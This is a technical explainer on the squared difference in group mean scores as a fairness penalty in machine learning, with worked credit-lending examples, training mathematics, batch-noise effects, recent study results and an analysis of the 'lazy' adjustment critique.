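# The squared difference in group mean scores as a fairness penalty, and the problem of "lazy" adjustment

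## Scores, groups and the gap between averages

In machine learning, the squared difference in group mean scores is a fairness penalty, an extra term that a developer adds to the training objective of a model that scores people. Its purpose is to give two groups similar average scores. It is one of the simplest tools in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions about loans, jobs or bail affect different groups of people. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), who all worked at the credit bureau Experian, wrote it in one line in *Counterfactual fairness*, mostly as a point of comparison for a more elaborate penalty of their own.

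### From past loans to a score

Suppose a lender has records of old loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower, called features, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. It also lists the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The lender wants a rule, or model, that turns a new applicant's features into an estimated probability of repayment. That estimate is the applicant's score.

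To find the rule, software starts with more or less arbitrary settings, scores all the past borrowers, and measures how far the scores were from what happened. This measure of error is called the loss. One common choice, cross-entropy, is −ln(score) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − score) for one who defaulted, so a score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the borrower repaid and 1.61 if not. The software averages the losses over all the records, adjusts the settings slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

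With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, training gives each person a score close to the repayment rate among people with the same features. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, states this result for squared-error loss, and it also holds for cross-entropy. Neither loss refers to groups. If one group in the records repaid less often, and the features even weakly predict who belongs to it, the scores will reproduce the difference.

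A lender turns scores into decisions by picking a cut-off and approving the people above it. If a bad approval and a bad refusal cost the same, a cut-off of one half minimises the total cost. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set a higher one. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, point out that practitioners often resist software that recommends a yes or no because it limits their autonomy, while a score leaves them room for judgement. So a lender may apply several cut-offs to the same scores over time, as its budget and appetite for risk change.

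The last term to define is the sensitive attribute, S, a characteristic such as sex or race that divides people into the groups being compared. Here S is either 0 or 1. Real populations do not always divide neatly into two groups, but using only two keeps the arithmetic short.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Here are four invented applicants, with the lender's decision at two possible cut-offs.

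| Applicant | S | Score | Cut-off 0.50 | Cut-off 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.90 | approve | approve |
| Ben | 1 | 0.60 | approve | refuse |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.70 | approve | approve |
| Dev | 0 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |

The mean gap is the average score in group 1 minus the average score in group 0, calculated without a cut-off. Ada and Ben average 0.75, and Cleo and Dev average 0.55, so the mean gap is 0.20.

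The acceptance-rate gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people above the cut-off. Much of the literature calls it the statistical parity difference. At a cut-off of 0.50, the lender approves everyone in group 1 and half of group 0, a gap of 50 percentage points. At 0.65, it approves half of each group, so the gap is zero, although nobody's score has changed. US employment guidelines, which Agarwal and colleagues quote, compare such rates as a ratio, which should be at least four-fifths. For these four applicants, the ratio is one half at the first cut-off and 1 at the second.

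The two gaps do have a connection. Cleo's 0.70 clears every cut-off from 0 up to 0.70, which is 70% of all the cut-offs there could be. The same goes for everyone, so a group's mean score equals its acceptance rate averaged over all possible cut-offs, and

mean gap = ∫₀¹ (acceptance-rate gap at cut-off t) dt.

In the table, the acceptance-rate gap is 0.5 for cut-offs between 0.40 and 0.60 and between 0.70 and 0.90, and zero elsewhere. Its average over all cut-offs is 0.20, the same as the gap in mean scores. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, prove that the absolute gap in mean scores never exceeds the average absolute gap in acceptance rates. It can be smaller, because an advantage for one group at low cut-offs may cancel an advantage for the other at high ones. In any case, a lender uses a single cut-off rather than the average of all of them.

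How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000. Without correction, the gap in mean scores between men and women was 25.93 percentage points, and the acceptance-rate gap, the difference in the share predicted to be high earners, was 21.84 points. Training with a penalty on the size of the mean gap cut that gap to 1.30 points, but the acceptance-rate gap only fell to 15.58. On ACS-Income, a newer and far larger census dataset with the same prediction task, the same penalty cut both gaps by a little under four-fifths. A small mean gap can therefore go with a small acceptance-rate gap, but the acceptance-rate gap has to be measured separately.

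Demographic parity is the condition that both quantities try to capture: group membership should make no difference to what comes out. It has a modest form and a demanding one. If it covers only the decisions, it requires a zero acceptance-rate gap at the cut-off in use. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to the scores themselves and require

P(score ≥ z | S = s) = P(score ≥ z), for both groups and for every z from 0 to 1.

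Under that condition the two groups have identical distributions of scores, and any single cut-off the lender applies to everyone will produce equal acceptance rates. Identical distributions also have identical averages, so the mean gap is zero, but a zero mean gap does not imply identical distributions. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) likewise separates "strong" demographic fairness from the "weak" form that it implies. None of these definitions depends on whether the applicants go on to repay.

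### Why leaving the attribute out does not remove the gap

A group-aware model receives the sensitive attribute S as an input when it scores someone, and a group-blind model does not. US lenders generally use group-blind models because fair-lending law forbids them to base decisions on race or sex. Researchers call the idea that withholding S makes a model fair "fairness through unawareness", and they usually mention this obvious remedy in order to explain why it fails.

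A group-blind model, which has no information about S, can still give the two groups different mean scores. Suppose the model uses only income and gives 0.90 to people with a high income and 0.60 to everyone else. If 70% of group 1 has a high income but only 40% of group 0 does, group 1 averages 0.81 and group 0 averages 0.72. The mean gap is 0.09, which is the difference between the two scores (0.30) times the difference in the share of high earners (0.30).

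In this example, income helps to predict both repayment and group membership. If the groups are equally large, a person with a high income has a probability of about 64% of belonging to group 1. A feature that reveals group membership, and so can stand in for it, is a proxy. Sharma (2026), writing from inside the lending industry in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Length of credit history is another, since it tracks age. A set of features can also be a proxy, even if each feature reveals little by itself. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the name on a résumé, which may reveal gender by itself, with a person's browsing history, which does so only when its entries are combined.

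Combinations of features are the harder case, because weak hints about group membership add up quickly. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. A guess at someone's group from one such feature is right 54% of the time. With 25 independent features the figure is 69%, and with 100 it is 84%. Deleting the few most suspicious columns therefore does little to hide group membership. According to *Classification*, in a large feature space, a model trained without the sensitive attribute will recover the same information from other features and end up as essentially the same model.

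Screening for proxies by correlation can also miss a feature that identifies only some members of a group. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for some people inside it. If "yes" cases are rare, the feature correlates only weakly with group membership. But anyone with a "yes" must belong to the group, so a flexible model can treat those people differently.

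Actual credit data fall short of the limit. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), models had modest success at recovering gender from the other columns of a credit dataset, with an area under the curve of up to 0.65. This means that, given a random man and a random woman, the best model ranked the pair correctly about 65 times in 100, against 50 for guessing. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status, and credit limits and bill amounts also helped. Gillis (2022) gives a legal analysis in *The Input Fallacy*, using a hypothetical lender whose algorithm learned from Boston mortgage applications and simulated defaults. She concludes that nobody can rule out that such an algorithm takes race into account, even if the lender has formally excluded it, and that the law should test a pricing model's outputs instead of policing its inputs.

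Blind and aware models can differ in how accurately they estimate a group's risk, contrary to the claim that they are essentially the same. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform that excluded race and gender from its model. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn roughly similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the White, Hispanic and Asian groups. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same features. This model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the inputs corrected the error, but it would be illegal for a lender to do so.

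The features in that audit held too little information about group to make the blind model accurate for each group, but this did not make the model neutral. A group-blind model can reproduce a gap in the data and add group-specific errors of its own, so reducing the gap takes more than removing the group column.

### Where a training penalty fits

Developers can intervene in the data before training, in the training itself, or in the decisions afterwards. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that change the data, 212 that change the training and 56 that adjust the results of a finished model (70 publications combine approaches, so the counts overlap). Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out the usual trade-offs. Repaired data will work with any standard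 learning method, but the repair may destroy legitimate and useful patterns. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, also found repairing the data intrusive and hard to justify, and chose to constrain the training instead. Adjusting decisions afterwards suits a system already in service because it needs no retraining, but it somewhat reduces the quality of the output. Changing the training typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, in Ferrara's assessment, but ties the method to a particular kind of model. That drawback matters less for a penalty such as the squared mean gap, which Di Stefano and colleagues could attach to any model that learns by following the slope of a loss.

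A penalty, in general, is a second cost next to the loss. Training then minimises

loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against prediction error. At λ = 0 the lender has its original model back. As λ grows, the software will accept worse predictions in return for a smaller penalty. It needs to know each past borrower's group to compute the penalty, but the finished model can score new applicants without that information, so a penalty of this kind can also shape a group-blind model.

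The squared mean gap penalty depends only on the two groups' average scores, so many different sets of scores would satisfy it. For the four people in the table, the lender could close the gap of 0.20 by subtracting 0.20 from Ada's and Ben's scores, or by adding 0.20 to Cleo's and Dev's. It could raise Dev's score from 0.40 to 0.80 and leave the other three alone. It could also look for better information and discover that Dev had been a good risk all along. Di Stefano and colleagues noted that one can shrink a gap in acceptance rates by changing outcomes group by group, regardless of anything else about the people, and called this "lazy penalization". People who ask for a smaller gap may want something else, and some would object only to the part of the gap that income and other relevant features don't explain. This raises the question of how a model changes people's scores when its training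 rewards a smaller gap, and whether anyone wanted those changes.

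## How the squared-gap penalty works and what it does well

A developer who adds the squared-gap penalty trains the model to minimise

loss + λ × (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 0)².

The mean gap for the four invented applicants was 0.20. Its square is 0.04, so the penalty adds 0.04 to the loss if λ is 1 and 0.40 if λ is 10. Squaring removes the sign, so gaps of equal size add the same penalty whichever group they favour. A developer who objects to a gap in only one direction can use a one-sided version. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a ranking method, DELTR, with a squared hinge term that is zero whenever the gap runs in the other direction.

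### One training step

At each step the software scores the past borrowers with the model's current settings, averages the scores in each group and takes the difference. It then works out how the penalty would respond if one person's score rose a little. If group 1 has n₁ members, raising one member's score raises the group's mean by 1/n₁ of that amount, so the penalty changes at the rate

2λ × mean gap / n₁ for each member of group 1, and

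−2λ × mean gap / n₀ for each member of group 0.

Training moves scores against these slopes. When group 1 has the higher mean score, the penalty pushes every score in group 1 down and every score in group 0 up. Neither formula includes anything about the person except their group, so Ada and Ben receive the same downward push, although Ada's score is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.60.

With λ = 1, the push on each of the four applicants is 2 × 0.20 / 2 = 0.20. Leaving the loss aside, suppose the software moves each score by a tenth of the push. Ada falls to 0.88 and Ben to 0.58, while Cleo rises to 0.72 and Dev to 0.42. The gap is now 0.16, so the next push is also 0.16, and each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

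The loss also pushes on each score, and its push does depend on the individual. If Ben repaid his loan, cross-entropy averaged over four people pushes his score up with a strength of 1/(4 × 0.60), or about 0.42. His score therefore still rises, but about half as fast as it would without the penalty. When the groups differ in size, the penalty pushes harder on each member of the smaller one. With 900 people in group 1 and 100 in group 0, the push on each member of group 0 is nine times as strong.

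Equal pushes can move scores by different amounts, because a model rarely sets each person's score separately. The software translates the pushes on the scores into changes in the model's settings, and each setting affects many people. Scores also move unequally because most models for yes-or-no outcomes first compute a number of any size, the logit, and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same small change in the logit moves a score of 0.50 almost three times as far as a score of 0.90.

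Di Stefano and colleagues write the objective as (1 − λ) × loss + λ × penalty. Dividing by 1 − λ does not change which model is best, so their λ corresponds to a weight of λ/(1 − λ) in the notation here. A λ of 0.5 is a weight of 1, and their largest value, 0.975, is a weight of 39. They raised λ in even steps of 0.025, but the last step took the weight from 19 to 39.

### Squares and absolute values

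Many developers penalise the absolute mean gap instead of its square. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, describe the absolute difference in means as the most common way to compare two groups' predictions in a penalty. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies this penalty to software that outlines objects in images, where the score is the probability that a pixel belongs to the object.

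The choice matters most when the gap is small. The absolute penalty pushes as hard at a gap of 0.001 as at a gap of 0.20. The push from the squared penalty is 200 times weaker at the smaller gap. To see the effect, suppose that narrowing the gap from 0.20 to G raises the loss by (0.20 − G)²/4. Minimising the total cost then gives these results:

| Penalty weight λ | Gap left by squared penalty | Gap left by absolute penalty |
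|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 39 | 0.001 | 0 |

Closing the last small part of the gap still reduces accuracy but barely lowers the squared penalty. A finite weight therefore leaves some gap whenever equal averages would reduce accuracy. The absolute penalty closes the gap completely once λ reaches 0.10.

The squared penalty is easier to minimize than the absolute value, which has a kink at zero where its slope jumps from −1 to +1. Software that takes fixed-size steps tends to overshoot the kink, reverse, and overshoot again. The slope of the squared penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes, so training settles down.

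A gap of exactly zero in the training data also may not hold for new people. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, trained neural networks with the absolute penalty on synthetic data and allowed a gap of 0.05. Although they chose λ on separate validation data, the networks often exceeded this limit. In one batch of experiments, seven of the 11 violations had gaps about seven times the limit or more.

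### The gap as a covariance

Some fairness methods limit the covariance between scores and group membership. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. With two groups, it is proportional to the gap between the groups' mean scores.

Let p₁ and p₀ be the groups' shares of the population, and m₁ and m₀ their mean scores. The product score × S is zero for everyone in group 0, so its average is p₁m₁. The average of S is p₁ and the average score is p₁m₁ + p₀m₀. Therefore

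Cov(score, S) = p₁m₁ − p₁(p₁m₁ + p₀m₀) = p₀p₁(m₁ − m₀).

For the four applicants this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05.

The identity helps interpret the constraints of Zafar and colleagues, who cap the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the model's decision boundary. In logistic regression, that distance is the logit, so with two groups their constraint limits the gap in mean logits to the cap divided by p₀p₁. A cap of 0.01 permits a gap of 0.04 between equally sized groups, but 0.11 if one group makes up a tenth of the population. Because the same cap is looser when the minority is smaller, a developer who copies a value from another dataset may get a weaker constraint than expected.

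A gap in mean logits also differs from a gap in mean scores. Two people with logits of 4 and 0 have the same average logit as two people with logits of 2 and 2, but the first pair's average score is 0.74 and the second pair's is 0.88.

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, penalise the variance of the groups' mean predictions. For two groups, this variance equals p₀p₁ × gap², which is the squared-gap penalty with a rescaled λ. The variance can also be used for an attribute with many values, such as age. Hardly anyone in the data may share a given value, leaving no group to average, so their method trains a second model to estimate the mean prediction at each value and updates it as the main model changes. As with two groups, everyone with the same value receives the same push, in proportion to the distance between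 the mean at that value and the overall mean.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea of equalising averages predates its use in neural networks. In 2013, Toon Calders and colleagues derived linear regression models that minimise squared error while keeping the average predictions for two groups equal. Troxell and colleagues cite this work for the criterion. Calders and colleagues used a hard constraint rather than a penalty, so the averages had to match however much accuracy was lost.

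A penalty version appeared in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) traces a series of methods by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues. Their first, in 2012, penalised an approximation of mutual information, a measure of any kind of statistical dependence, between predicted ratings and the sensitive attribute. In 2013, they introduced terms that are faster to compute and penalise differences between the groups' ratings. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Kamishima co-wrote, gives the "mean matching" term as minus the squared difference between the groups' mean ratings. These methods subtract the term, as a measure of independence, from the loss, so the effect is to add the squared gap. By 2018, Kamishima and colleagues were also matching the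 second moment, which brings in the spread of the ratings. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) lists mean matching beside methods that match distributions.

Predicted ratings can be averaged directly. For a yes-or-no outcome, a neural network produces a logit, which the sigmoid converts to a probability, and the developer has to choose which of the two to average. Di Stefano and colleagues average the estimated probabilities, while Troxell and colleagues average the logits.

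### What the penalty needs, and what it can do without

The penalty's most important technical strength is its slope. The mean gap responds to every change in every score, so a training method that follows slopes can use even small improvements. A developer who cares about acceptance rates might prefer to penalise the acceptance-rate gap itself, but that gap doesn't respond to every change. If the cut-off is 0.50, raising Dev's score from 0.40 to 0.45 leaves him refused and the acceptance rates unchanged, so the training method gets no signal that his score has moved in a useful direction. However, a smaller mean gap may bring only a modest reduction in the acceptance-rate gap, as the Adult results in the previous section showed.

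The slope also lets the penalty work with different kinds of model. Neural networks need only the slope, but boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, often need the curvature too. The popular XGBoost software, for example, uses the slope and curvature of the objective for each person. The squared gap has both, and Di Stefano and colleagues supplied the curvature for all their penalties.

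XGBoost, however, uses only the curvature from changing one person's score at a time. In a group of 1,000, raising one score by 0.1 moves the mean by 0.0001, but a tree that raises all 1,000 scores by 0.1 moves it by 0.1. The individual curvatures therefore understate how quickly the gap will respond, and with a large λ a new tree can overshoot. Smaller steps help. Di Stefano and colleagues also found that, for high values of λ, it helped to start training with a small value and raise it slowly.

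Their experiments provide little evidence of how well this penalty works in boosted trees, because they tested it only with logistic regression, on 100,000 synthetic records in which the groups' rates of good outcomes differed by 54 percentage points. In that test, the acceptance-rate gap at a cut-off of 0.50 fell almost to zero as λ rose. All their XGBoost results concern their causal penalty, so the paper's only support for using the squared gap with trees is mathematical.

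A second practical advantage is that the finished model does not need the group label, which matters to a lender that is not allowed to base decisions on sex or race. The lender still needs the labels for training, and Di Stefano and colleagues acknowledge that these can be difficult to obtain.

The squared gap requires only a column of scores and a column of group labels. The causal penalty in the same paper depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which characteristics influence which others, and on the assumption that no hidden common cause links group membership to the outcome. Doing without the graph leaves the developer with less work and less to argue about, but the squared gap penalizes the whole difference between groups, including any part that people might consider justified.

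With linear regression, the penalty also cannot cause training to get stuck in a poor local minimum. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of features, so its mean gap is the same weighted sum applied to the differences between the groups' average features. This gap is linear in the weights, so its square is convex, or bowl-shaped. Squared prediction error is convex too, and so is the sum of the two. Ordinary matrix algebra gives the solution directly. Logistic regression has the same guarantee against poor local minima if the penalty uses the gap in mean logits, but not if it uses the gap in mean scores, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Neural networks lack this guarantee with or without the penalty.

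Penalising only averages can also preserve useful information. Petrulionyte and colleagues built an artificial problem with two input features. The average of one changed with the sensitive attribute, while only the spread of the other did. A penalty on averages should discourage use of the first but not the second. One of their two training methods did this, and stayed close to the best achievable trade-off over almost the full range. Penalties that target complete independence between predictions and the attribute tend to discourage use of both features. Whether a difference in spread is harmless depends on what the scores are for.

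### Noise in small batches

Neural networks usually train on a small random sample of records at each step, called a batch. For the ordinary loss this is harmless on average, because the average loss in a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in the full data. The squared gap does not have this property. Each group's mean in the batch misses the true mean by a random error. The errors cancel out over many batches, but their squares do not. If a batch contains n₁ and n₀ people from the two groups, and their scores have variances var₁ and var₀, then

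expected penalty = gap² + var₁/n₁ + var₀/n₀.

With 32 people from each group and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the scores, the variance is 0.0625 and the last two terms add up to about 0.0039. The average penalty for a model with no true gap therefore equals the penalty for a gap of 6.25 percentage points.

The extra terms affect training because they shrink when the scores within a group move closer together. In small batches, the squared-gap penalty therefore also penalizes differences between scores within a group. With λ = 39, the noise in this example adds 0.15 to the total loss, while a model that gives everyone a score of 0.50 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. With λ = 1,000, the noise would add 3.9, and giving everyone the same score would result in a much lower total loss than making useful distinctions.

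The problem is worse when one group is small. In a batch of 64 with only six people from group 0, the noise looks like a gap of 0.11. In a batch of 16, a group that makes up a tenth of the population will be missing nearly one time in five, so its average can't be computed.

The simplest remedy is a larger batch. The *fairret* paper (2023), which presents a software library of fairness penalties, compared the value of one penalty for an unfair model in batches of different sizes with its value on all 39,133 test records. In very small batches the value was mostly meaningless. From about 1,024 records it was close to the value on the full test set, and the paper used 4,096 to be safe. That penalty was not the squared gap, but the squared gap's formula also implies less noise in larger batches. With 512 people in each group, the noise in the example above falls to the equivalent of a 0.016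 gap.

A developer who cannot use large batches can correct the estimate by dividing each group's score variance by the group's size in the batch and subtracting both results from the squared gap. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves that a broad class of fairness penalties has this upward bias in finite samples. It also constructs unbiased gradient estimates for several of them, including a family of distances whose simplest form is the squared mean gap. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) tested a different penalty, also designed for small batches, on the Adult census data. With just four records per batch, this penalty came close to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that it achieved with the full data. At a batch size of one, none of the three rival methods could beat a naive baseline. Small batches can therefore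 work, but not with a penalty simply copied from the full-data formula.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent research uses the squared gap both as a tool and as a baseline. Petrulionyte and colleagues tested their generalised version on 21 public datasets, 11 times each. They compared methods by prediction error at three limits on the remaining disparity, and one of their two training methods had the lowest error most often at every limit. They also predicted violent crime rates for 1,994 US communities, with a sensitive attribute made up of ten demographic percentages. Both of their methods were among the best on this dataset, but an existing penalty on statistical dependence was too, so targeting only averages brought no clear advantage.

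Troxell and colleagues got much worse results when they used the penalty as a baseline. They trained networks to predict defaults among 2,102 loans to small businesses, and penalised the squared gap in mean logits between rural and other businesses and between new and established ones. With a weight of 1,000 and a permitted gap of 0.01, the model predicted the same class for every business. Its area under the curve, a measure of how well it ranks businesses by risk, was about 45% lower on average over 25 random splits of the data. Smaller weights did not solve the problem, because slight increases in λ often made the model predict that every business would default or that none would.

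The same thing happened on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, where the networks had to tell whether the person was smiling. Networks with the squared-gap penalty were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers' own method, a final "fairness layer" that adjusts the network's outputs until the group averages agree, was right between 81% and 92% of the time, depending on the network. When they loosened the permitted gap tenfold, accuracy with the penalty rose to 65% and 71% on two of the five networks and stayed near 50% on the others.

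The results are bad, but the test was unusually hard for a penalty. On CelebA the permitted gap in mean logits was only 0.001. Suppose the logits have a standard deviation of 2 and each group has 10,000 people in the test data. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about 0.028, even for a model with no gap in the wider population. The fairness layer can cancel a chance gap because it receives each person's group when it adjusts the outputs. A penalised network sees only the photograph, so it cannot do this, and its only reliable way to stay within such a limit is to give everybody nearly the same logit. The small-batch noise also pushes the network towards doing this, although the researchers did not test how much it contributed. Their results are good evidence against using a very large λ to force a near-zero gap, but weaker evidence about a moderate λ and a gap of a percentage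 point or two.

Researchers also use the mean gap in work on training language models, though so far more as a measurement than as a penalty. Developers often train a reward model to score a language model's answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers, and then tune the language model to earn high scores. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines a reward model as fair if its average scores are nearly equal across social groups, and uses this as a benchmark. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness into the reward model's training, but it equalises how often the model agrees with human preferences in each group rather than the average scores.

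There is good reason to hesitate before turning the benchmark into a squared-gap penalty, because a reward model could reduce the penalty to zero without changing how it ranks the answers to any prompt. Each group in the benchmark has its own distribution of prompts. Training on pairs of answers determines only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, so the overall level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary. If the groups' prompts do not overlap, the model could close the gap by adding a constant to every score on one group's prompts.

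## The "lazy" adjustment argument, premise by premise

Di Stefano and colleagues made their remark about "lazy penalization" in a single sentence, right after defining the acceptance-rate gap. They reasoned that the definition does not tie the model's decisions to any measurement of the people concerned, so a developer can change those decisions "independent of all other attributes". They supported this with no proof or experiment, and they did not repeat it when they introduced the squared gap in mean scores. They used that penalty "for illustrative purposes", to represent a worldview they called "we're all equal", in which groups should receive balanced outcomes. They contrasted it with "what you see is what you get", in which the data are assumed accurate and people who look similar in the data should receive similar outcomes.

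The remark also applies to mean scores. An acceptance rate is the mean of decisions coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the mean gap uses scores instead of those decisions. If anything, lazy adjustment is easier with scores, because the gap can shrink without anyone crossing the cut-off.

### The three premises

Spelled out, the objection to the squared-gap penalty runs like this:

1. The penalty depends only on the two groups' average scores.
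2. Any scores with equal averages therefore have a penalty of zero, however they treat individuals.
3. Training may therefore settle on scores that disregard relevant facts about people.

The first premise just describes the formula, and the second follows from it. Of the four invented applicants, Ada and Ben belong to group 1, and Cleo and Dev belong to group 0. Here are three ways to close the gap between the two groups' mean scores.

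| | Original score | Equal shifts | Same score for all | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Cleo | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Dev | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mean gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared change | – | 0.0100 | 0.0325 | 0.1000 |

The penalty is zero in all three cases. It would also be zero, on average, if the lender drew every applicant's score at random from the same range. The stricter form of demographic parity, which requires the groups to have identical score distributions, would not rule out these useless solutions either. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues point out in *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration* that every constant score satisfies it.

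The third premise is the weak point, because training minimises the sum of the penalty and the prediction loss. Among sets of scores with zero penalty, it therefore favours the one with the lowest loss. Suppose the original scores are the applicants' true chances of repaying. Under squared-error loss, the expected error of any new set of scores is then the unavoidable error due to chance plus the mean squared change from the original scores. The equal shifts add 0.01, the constant score adds more than three times as much, and reversing the order adds ten times as much.

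A larger λ does not alter this ranking, since λ times zero is still zero.

### The best scores when the model knows the group

It is possible to work out exactly which scores a group-aware model should give. Let r be a person's original score, r′ the new one, G the mean gap that remains after training, and p₁ and p₀ the groups' shares of the population. With n people in total, raising one person's score slightly changes the mean squared error at the rate 2(r′ − r)/n. If that person is in group 1, it changes the penalty at the rate 2λG/(p₁n). At the minimum the two rates cancel, which gives

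r′ = r − λG/p₁ for everyone in group 1, and

r′ = r + λG/p₀ for everyone in group 0.

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the person, apart from the original score and the group. Everyone in a group moves by the same amount. To find the remaining gap, subtract the two shifts from the original gap:

G = original gap − λG/p₁ − λG/p₀, so G = original gap / (1 + λ/(p₀p₁)).

If two equally large groups average 0.60 and 0.40 and λ = 1, then p₀p₁ is 0.25 and the remaining gap is 0.20/5 = 0.04. Each group's average moves by 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, so the averages end up at 0.52 and 0.48.

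Equal shifts change a group's average with the least added loss. If the average has to fall by 0.08, the mean squared change is 0.08² plus the variance of the individual changes, so uneven changes add to the loss without reducing the penalty. The sum of the loss and the penalty is also strictly convex in the scores (it curves upwards in every direction), so it has exactly one minimum. A lender with plenty of data and a flexible model therefore doesn't have several equally good solutions from which training could pick a bad one.

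The smaller group's mean shifts more. If group 0 makes up a tenth of the population, the same λ leaves a gap of about 0.017, with group 0's mean rising by 0.165 and group 1's falling by 0.018. In every case the population's overall average does not change, because the two shifts, weighted by group size, add up to zero.

Suppose a linear regression computes the score as an intercept, plus a coefficient times S, plus a weighted sum of income, debts and other features. Adding 0.08 to the intercept and subtracting 0.16 from the coefficient on S produces exactly the shifts in the example. The regression therefore reaches the best solution without changing the weights on income or debts.

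Squared error has one awkward consequence for probabilities. Someone in group 1 with an original score of 0.05 would end up at −0.03. Cross-entropy avoids this, because its cost rises without limit as a score approaches the wrong end of the scale. The same calculation with cross-entropy gives

r′ = r − 2λG × r′(1 − r′)/p₁ in group 1, and

r′ = r + 2λG × r′(1 − r′)/p₀ in group 0.

The product r′(1 − r′) is 0.25 at a score of 0.50 but only about 0.02 at 0.98, so scores near the middle move most and none leaves the range from 0 to 1. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, derived the same curve for a closely related problem, in which they minimised cross-entropy while capping the distance between each group's mean score and the overall mean. They call this condition mean score parity. They also proved that the adjustment preserves the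 order of people who have the same multiplier, as two people in the same group do when the model knows the group.

Here are the best scores for the four applicants under each loss, with λ chosen so that both leave a gap of about 0.04.

| | Original score | Squared error, λ = 1 | Cross-entropy, λ ≈ 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
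| Dev | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Under cross-entropy, Ben loses twice as much as Ada because his score is nearer the middle. His income and debts affect the loss only through his score, so anyone else in group 1 with a score of 0.60 would lose the same amount.

### How much of the charge survives

Under squared error, the adjustment is "lazy" because the change to a person's score depends only on their group, as Di Stefano and colleagues described. The adjusted score still contains everything the model learned from the person's features, so income and repayment history still count. Ada stays ahead of Ben, and Cleo ahead of Dev, by the same 0.30 as before.

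The adjustment changes comparisons across groups. Ada originally scored 0.20 more than Cleo, but after the squared-error adjustment she scores 0.04 more. When the gap between the group means is fully closed, they tie at 0.80. Anyone who thinks the original scores were accurate, and that applicants are owed accurate scores, will object to this even though the model preserves the order within each group.

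The more serious part of the charge is that the model does not identify the errors behind the gap. Suppose Dev's credit file omits several years of rent that he always paid on time, and a complete file would have given him 0.80. That correction alone would close the gap. Equal shifts also close it, but they raise Dev only to 0.50, raise Cleo to 0.80 for no reason connected with her, and lower Ada and Ben by 0.10 each. The scores as a whole still become more accurate. Before the shifts, Dev's score was 0.40 too low, a mean squared error of 0.04 over the four applicants. Afterward, his score is 0.30 too low and the other three are each off by 0.10, an error of 0.03. A uniform shift can thus offset part of a measurement error that falls mainly on one group, but it cannot show whose file is wrong.

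The training objective also doesn't reward developers for investigating why a group's scores are low. Wei and colleagues found that altering people's features as well as their scores could not give a better balance of accuracy and fairness, because their measures of both depend only on the scores. This result assumes that the original scores are the best available estimates. By that standard, a lender that adds 0.08 to every score in group 0 has nothing left to do, and would gain nothing by finding out why the scores were low.

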